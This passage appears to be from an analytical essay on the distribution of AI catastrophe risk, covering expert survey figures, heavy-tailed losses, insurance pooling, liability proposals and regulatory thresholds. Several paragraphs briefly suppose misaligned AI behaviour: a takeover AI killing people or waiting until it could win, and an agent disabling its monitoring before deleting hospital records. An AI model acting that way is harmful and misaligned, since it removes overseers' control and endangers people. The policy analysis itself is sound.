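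Other people expect a far larger share of the damage to come from extinction. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, estimated about a 12% chance of doom and at least a 9% chance of extinction by 2050, or three-quarters of the total. Christiano's figures imply a share of at most 43% (20/46), and probably less, because a disaster that kills most people may not kill everyone.

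Since then, the argument has been about what an AI would gain by killing people. While it was still gaining power, it might need human allies and avoid offending them. Once it was secure, people would no longer threaten it, and supporting them might take a billionth of its resources or less. Even slight concern for people, or a small advantage from trading with them, could be enough for it to keep them alive. But a violent takeover could kill hundreds of millions or billions of people before the AI was secure. An AI with no concern for people might also use the land and energy they needed.

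Definitions can hide this disagreement. One forecasting project counted only extinction or a collapse that, for a million years, kept either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. One critic expected most takeovers to leave some people alive and the economy growing fast, and so thought the definition would capture only about a quarter of existential catastrophes from AI.

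The same ambiguity affects news reports. In September 2026, Christiano said there was a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Chivers (2026) reported this as support for a warning about extinction in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. But Christiano's phrase also covers a takeover that most people survive.

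### What AI researchers expect

The largest set of answers about good and bad futures comes from Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they asked researchers to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. The researchers then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the results for all 2,704 responses:

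| Long-run outcome | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, such as people soon flourishing far more than now | 23% | 10% |
| On balance good | 29% | 25% |
| Roughly neutral | 21% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 9% | 5% |

This is the latest edition with published figures. AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) mentions a 2024 edition whose results were still to come.

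The medians and the means each have a single peak, at "on balance good", and fall towards each end. Individual answers ranged from extreme optimism to extreme pessimism, and 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremes. A forecast can do that without having two peaks, for example by putting 5% on each extreme and 90% in the middle. Grace and colleagues don't report how many forecasts had a dip in the middle. But the two extremes average 32% together, so at most 40% of respondents can have given nearly all-or-nothing forecasts, with 80% or more on the two extremes combined.

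The commentary *AI Impacts Survey* argues that expecting a middling or neutral outcome "makes little sense". But the respondents may have been using a different scale. A world somewhat happier than today's would be "on balance good" in the survey, but could have less than 1% of the value of the best feasible future. Someone who holds the binary view could therefore place all four of the survey's upper categories in the lower peak.

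The wording also affects the answers. The mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, well below the same survey's mean of 16.2% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Both questions combine extinction with other terrible outcomes, so neither shows how many deaths the researchers expected.

About 15% of those invited took part. AI Impacts found that respondents who had thought little about the subject gave a median 5% chance of extinction or disempowerment, the same as the whole group, so the participation of people already worried about AI doesn't explain that figure. The share of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that three-quarters of a different group of forecasters gave such outcomes more than a 10% chance.

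A newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), covers how much AI will change society but doesn't separate good changes from bad ones. Experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter about as much as electricity, a 24% chance that it will matter as much as agriculture, and an 11% chance that it will matter as much as the rise of humans. Their average forecast has a single peak, at the level of electricity. An all-or-nothing future would probably need the largest kind of change, which could still come after 2040.

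### Which conclusions depend on the measure

The power laws for wars and epidemics describe only deaths. Nobody has a record of civilisations whose long-run futures went wrong, so there is no similar curve to extrapolate for lost long-run value. The finding that almost any power law makes intermediate catastrophes more common than extinction is also limited to deaths, because most of those catastrophes might do little permanent harm.

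Whether an AI takeover is an all-or-nothing event also depends on how harm is measured, though the probability of a takeover does not. If harm is measured in deaths, an all-or-nothing outcome requires the AI to kill nearly everyone, whereas if it is measured in lost long-run value, the AI only has to keep control and use almost none of its resources for anything good.

Priorities can change as well. The table shows what would happen to Christiano's figures if someone halved each risk without affecting the others:

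| Risk halved | Fall in the chance that most people die | Fall in the chance of a damaged future |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 5.5 points | 11 points |
| Mass death without a takeover | 4.5 points | 4.5 points |
| Other lasting damage | 0 | 7.5 points |

Halving the risk of takeover does the most good whether we count deaths or damaged futures. The next priority would be preventing wars and terrorism if we count deaths, or preventing permanent dictatorships and other irreversible mistakes if we count damaged futures.

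## What does the shape change for insurance, liability and safety rules?

Hazards that do the same harm on average can call for different precautions. Three made-up hazards illustrate this, each with an average cost of $1 billion a year. In the first, companies have about 1,000 small accidents a year at $1 million each. In the second, they have about 0.63 accidents a year, and the costs follow a power law with a tail index of 0.6, close to the indices for deaths in wars and epidemics. These costs start at $1 million, and anything above $10 trillion counts as $10 trillion. The third hazard is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a single $10 trillion disaster, with no other losses.

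| | Small accidents | Power law | Rare disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a year costs more than $1 billion | About 50% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Fall in average cost if engineers prevent nine in ten accidents below $1 billion | 90% | 1.3% | 0 |
| Share of average cost within the first $50 billion of each event | 100% | 12% | 0.5% |

Routine safety work removes most of the first hazard but barely affects the other two. With the power law, stopping accidents from growing would help far more. If no accident could cost more than $1 billion, the average cost would fall by 98%. With the rare disaster, safety depends on preventing one event, and almost every year passes without any sign of whether the precautions work.

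### When sharing losses makes them worse

Insurers usually model a year's losses as a random number of events, each with a random cost. If there are λ events a year on average, and each costs μ on average, the expected yearly loss is λ × μ. An insurer charges this amount plus a margin, and keeps capital in reserve for bad years. Pooling makes the reserve affordable. With 100 independent policies, the average loss per policy typically varies a tenth as much as the loss on a single policy.

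That calculation requires losses with a finite variance, whereas an uncapped power law with a tail index of 1 or less has an infinite average. Suppose n policyholders share their losses equally, so that each pays more than x when the total exceeds nx. Because a huge total under a power law almost always comes from one huge loss, the chance for large x is about n times the chance that a single loss exceeds nx:

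P(L₁ + … + Lₙ > nx) ≈ n × P(L > nx) = n¹⁻ᵃ × P(L > x)

With 100 policyholders and a tail index of 2, pooling makes a very large bill 100 times less likely for each policyholder. With an index of 1 it makes almost no difference, and with an index of 0.5 it makes such a bill ten times more likely. In that last case, if each company has one loss of at least $1 million, a company on its own has a 1% chance of losing $10 billion or more. In a pool of 100, it has about a 10% chance of owing that much as its share.

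Vincent (2025), in *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance*, gives conditions under which pooling losses with an infinite average raises the risk of exceeding any loss threshold. *Distributionally Robust Inference for Extreme Value-at-Risk* (2019) similarly finds that, when potential losses have an infinite average, holding a single asset is safer than spreading money over several independent ones.

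Insurers can make pooling work again by limiting what each policy pays. In the example, a limit of $100 million per policy would let an insurer with about 270 independent policies keep the typical variation in its average loss to 10%. With a limit of $10 billion, it would need about 3,300. But the company, its victims or the government would still have to bear the part of each loss above the limit.

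Policies on AI systems also aren't independent, because many customers use the same few models. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, show what this does to a pool. Suppose there is a probability q each year of a failure that affects every policy, with an average loss of S per policy in such a year and I in an ordinary year. As the number of policies grows, the variance of the average loss approaches

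q(1 − q)(S − I)²

which doesn't depend on the number of policies. If q is 1%, S is $5 million and I is $10,000, the average loss is about $60,000 per policy. The standard deviation stays near $500,000 however many customers the insurer signs up. This happens even if no single loss has a heavy tail, so an insurer needs to know how losses are connected as well as how large each one can be.

### Fewer incidents per use, larger losses

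Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, look for signs of both problems in insurance for AI agents. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and others work for insurers and AI developers, so many have an interest in a larger market. The company combined several public measures of AI incidents and of AI use. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew about 4.5-fold each year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years.

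The largest losses seem to have grown. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy that the airline had to honour. By 2025, a Minnesota solar company was suing Google over false statements in AI search results that it said had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Families have also brought a growing number of lawsuits over deaths. Trout and colleagues conclude that the tail may be getting heavier, but they say the data on incidents per use are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions.

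The evidence on the largest losses is weaker still, because it consists of a few well-known cases. The largest loss also tends to grow when there are more incidents, even if the distribution stays the same. With four times as many incidents, the typical largest loss is four times as large if the tail index is 1, and sixteen times as large if it is 0.5. To show that the tail had changed, researchers would have to compare the share of incidents above a fixed cost from year to year. If incidents per use fall by 80% but the average incident costs five times as much, an insurer's expected claims per use stay the same.

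Most insurers haven't priced any of this. As of March 2026, over 90% of their exposure to AI agents was in older policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude AI. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for disasters below $50 billion and virtually none for larger ones. The failed CrowdStrike software update of 2024, which cost the United States tens of billions of dollars, falls below that limit. The last row of the table at the start of this section uses the same limit and shows how little of the average cost such insurance would cover if losses follow a heavy power law.

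One proposal for larger disasters is to layer the cover, as the United States does for nuclear power. Ordinary insurers pay the first $500 million or so of a nuclear accident, the industry as a whole pays about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. Applied to the made-up hazards, the first two layers would pay 7% of the average cost of the power law and about 0.1% of the average cost of the rare disaster. The government has so far made a modest profit on the nuclear scheme, but this is little evidence that it charges enough, because it would probably have made a profit under either of those hazards too.

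Insurance can also affect how large a disaster becomes. Trout and colleagues estimate that the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost the United States about $150 billion, including $56 billion for deaths and destroyed property. Much of the rest came from frightened consumers. Insurers also stopped covering terrorism, which halted construction projects and grounded aircraft until the government stepped in. If insurers stopped covering AI in the same way, a disaster with $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion. Promising government cover in advance could therefore make the tail thinner, unless it also made companies careless.

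### Putting a price on disasters that haven't happened

The loss model needs a list of things that can go wrong, and for AI the list is incomplete. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to extend it. One group writes a detailed story about a disaster. A separate group of underwriters estimates how likely it is in a given period and what it would cost. The organisers add the product of these two estimates, λ × μ, to a running total, publish the result and commission another story.

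American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, the government asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb at a specific street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023. The scenario specified 100 pounds of TNT, 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium and the wind direction. Carpenter and colleagues sketch an AI version, in which a terrorist uses an AI model to help make a nerve agent and leaves traces of it in twenty New York subway cars, exposing 5,000 passengers.

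An analyst who relies on past events will probably notice only some of these dangers. If the analyst counts only a share π of an imagined risk, the estimate is too low by (1 − π) × λ × μ, where λ is the yearly chance of the disaster and μ is its cost. For a $20 billion disaster with a 1 in 500 chance each year, the expected loss is $40 million a year, so an analyst who counts a quarter of it misses $30 million. The procedure can also correct exaggeration, because the underwriters didn't write the story and are free to decide that a vivid disaster is extremely unlikely.

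*Dark Speculation* contains no estimates of AI losses, and its mathematics suits thin tails better than heavy ones. The model assumes that the average loss, the variance and every higher moment are finite, which isn't true of any power law without a maximum. With heavy tails, the total expected loss can depend largely on a single scenario. If nine scenarios each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of costing $10 billion, their expected losses add up to $90 million a year. A tenth, with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of costing $10 trillion, adds $100 million. An error in that one small probability can then affect the total more than everything the underwriters know about the other nine. Publishing the chance that losses exceed each of several amounts would help readers see where the total comes from.

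Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some of the stories secret, because a hostile AI might choose a form of attack that people haven't imagined and prepared for.

For ordinary failures, insurers could use records of what agents do. Xu and colleagues estimate losses from an agent's recorded actions, such as deleting a file or moving money, and from what the customer has at stake. In tests on 1,000 real records of coding agents, using the records to decide when to stop a risky action cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. The costs came from fixed rules, because AI agents have no completed histories of insurance claims yet. A disaster that happens once in 10,000 tasks would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1,000.

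### Punitive damages for a disaster that didn't happen

Ordinary liability law, like insurance, works poorly for very large losses. A company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little reason to prevent a disaster that would cost a hundred times as much. Gabriel Weil of the University of Houston Law Center, who co-wrote *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, proposes making companies pay for such risks before a disaster happens. When an AI system causes moderate harm and the case reveals a risk of harm too large to insure, the court would add punitive damages that reflect the larger risk.

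Let p be the yearly chance of a moderate accident, q the yearly chance of an uninsurable disaster, and H the cost of that disaster. To make the company face the full expected cost, the punitive damages D for each moderate accident would have to be

D = qH / p

Suppose the disaster would cost $10 trillion and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, so its expected cost is $1 billion a year. If moderate accidents have a 2% chance each year and cost $100 million, ordinary compensation averages only $2 million a year. Punitive damages of $50 billion per accident would add an average of $1 billion a year, enough to cover the disaster's expected cost.

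The formula stops working when moderate accidents are very rare. If p were also 1 in 10,000, D would be $10 trillion. A company that could pay at most $500 billion would face the full expected cost only if p were at least 0.2%. Weil accepts that the proposal would work poorly if people expect few warning shots, because it can deter large disasters only if they are linked to smaller, more likely ones. If a hostile AI waited until it could win, courts would have no earlier case to judge.

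The moderate and extreme harms also need to share causes. Otherwise a company could avoid punitive damages by preventing the small, visible failures and leaving the large risk as it was. This resembles the climbing argument against safety measures, except that here the law would reward the wrong precautions. In principle the formula corrects for this, because halving p doubles D. But courts can't measure p and q accurately, and D can't exceed what the company can pay. If the company in the example cut its yearly chance of a moderate accident from 2% to 0.1%, D should rise to $1 trillion. The company could pay only half of that, so its expected bill would fall by half while the chance of the disaster stayed the same.

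Weil's answer is to apply punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the moderate harm would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. Suppose an agent turns off its monitoring software and then deletes a hospital's records. More secure monitoring would have prevented the accident and would also make it harder for a stronger agent to escape control, so punitive damages should be high. A chatbot that invents a refund policy needs a better check on its answers, which would do almost nothing to prevent a takeover. This rule makes the incentive more accurate, but a court would have to estimate how a precaution would affect a disaster that has never happened.

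Other reforms would increase the money available to pay damages. Trout and colleagues describe one that would make the rest of the industry pay whatever a bankrupt developer can't, which would give each company a reason to watch its rivals. If the industry could pay $5 trillion, the lowest workable value of p in the example would fall from 0.2% to 0.02%. Scholars disagree about punitive damages, because limiting or banning them would make liability easier to insure.

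### Where safety rules draw the line

Laws and company policies have to specify how much harm triggers a duty. California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk partly by how many people a single incident could kill or seriously injure. New York's RAISE Act now uses the same figures. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has companies report serious incidents as the EU's AI Act defines them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers only what the company calls severe harm.

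| Rule | Harm that counts | Shape it suits |
|---|---|---|
| EU code, serious incidents | One death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Smooth, with small events that help to predict large ones |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Smooth, with fairly frequent mid-sized disasters |
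| OpenAI, severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Very heavy-tailed or two-peaked |

If deaths follow a power law with an index of 0.6, about ten times as many incidents kill at least one person as kill at least 50. Only one in sixteen of the incidents that kill at least 50 kills at least 5,000. The European threshold would therefore provide much more data for estimating the tail. In an all-or-nothing world, the choice between thresholds of 50 and 5,000 deaths would hardly matter, because the same disaster would cross both, and there might be no survivors to report it.

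A yes-or-no definition also hides how bad an incident was. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) argues that a fat-tailed hazard has no typical disaster, so it makes little sense to ask only whether one has happened. Regulators who want to learn the shape of the distribution need the size of every reported incident, including those far above the definition's threshold. They would need to add up connected harms too, since SB 53 counts damage from a single incident and would miss thousands of small frauds by the same model.

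To prevent an all-or-nothing disaster, a rule has to apply before anyone is hurt. Under SB 53's one trigger of this kind, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. What a rule treats as a warning can matter more than the number of deaths it specifies. The RAISE bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a higher threshold than SB 53, at 100 deaths or serious injuries, but it went further by also covering a model that acted without a user's request, if the incident gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That helps to explain why the bill's sponsor thought an earlier version would have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which killed nobody.

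The EU code and OpenAI's framework also tie precautions to what a model can do, such as help make a biological weapon. These capability limits suit harms that become possible only once a model passes a certain level of ability, provided that someone tests the model in time and the test measures the right ability. They are less useful against accidents with weaker systems, which could cause most of the harm if harm is spread smoothly across every scale.

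### Can the expected loss be infinite?

Economists have had a similar argument about climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) asks how much consumption people should give up today to guarantee one extra unit in the future. In a standard model, the value of that unit is proportional to C^(−η), where C is future consumption as a share of today's and η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, the unit is worth 100 times more if consumption falls by 90% than if it stays the same, and 10,000 times more if it falls by 99%.

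If growth rates followed a bell curve with a known spread, the expected value of an extra unit would be finite. But people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, and allowing for the possibility that it is larger than they think gives the growth rates a power-law tail. For more severe collapses, the probability then falls more slowly than the value of an extra unit rises, so the expected value is infinite however many observations there are.

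To get a finite answer, Weitzman sets a lower limit on consumption, based on how much people would pay to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that ends civilisation. If they value civilisation at 100 times yearly consumption per person, the limit is about 1% of today's consumption, and at 1,000 times it is about 0.1%. Under the "dismal theorem", the expected value grows without bound as the value placed on civilisation does. A comparison of costs and benefits can then depend mostly on the value placed on civilisation, which nobody knows.

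Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replies that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. It treats zero consumption as infinitely bad, which implies that people would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small its chance of hitting the Earth. An infinite expected loss also doesn't show which policy is best. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, they wouldn't affect the choice between policies.

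Nordhaus also checked whether real economic disasters have a heavy enough tail. In a simplified version of the theorem, 1/C follows a power law with tail index a. The draft says that the expected value is infinite only if risk aversion, η, is at least a + 1, so an index of 3 would require a risk aversion of 4. This confuses two exponents, much as Grilo's calculation about wars did. The 1 should be added to the exponent of the density of C near zero, which is a − 1, but the draft adds it to an index measured from an exceedance curve. The correct requirement is that η is at least a, which is easier to meet.

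The index for falls in output across 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 was 4.22, far above the risk aversion of 2 that Weitzman considers plausible. For falls of more than 70%, it was only 2.36, with a standard error of 0.75. The reply therefore holds for ordinary slumps but is much less certain to hold for the worst ones. None of these falls hit the whole world at once, either. Dethier argues that the two economists disagree less about the evidence than about which possibilities a policy should consider.

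Expected deaths from AI can't be infinite, but it still matters which possibilities planners include. Nordhaus, who lists "robotic enslavement" among the extreme events worth attention, suggests a test and illustrates it with rules for building near an earthquake fault. Planners first consider only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance each year, then include rarer and rarer ones. If the safe distance from the fault soon stops changing, they can ignore even rarer earthquakes.

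A rule that ignores anything rarer than a 100-year disaster counts 1.4% of the average cost of the power-law hazard at the start of this section. Moving the cutoff to 1,000 years raises this to 7%, and moving it to 10,000 years raises it to about a third. For the rare disaster, the 100-year and 1,000-year cutoffs exclude the entire cost of $1 billion a year, while the 10,000-year cutoff includes all of it.
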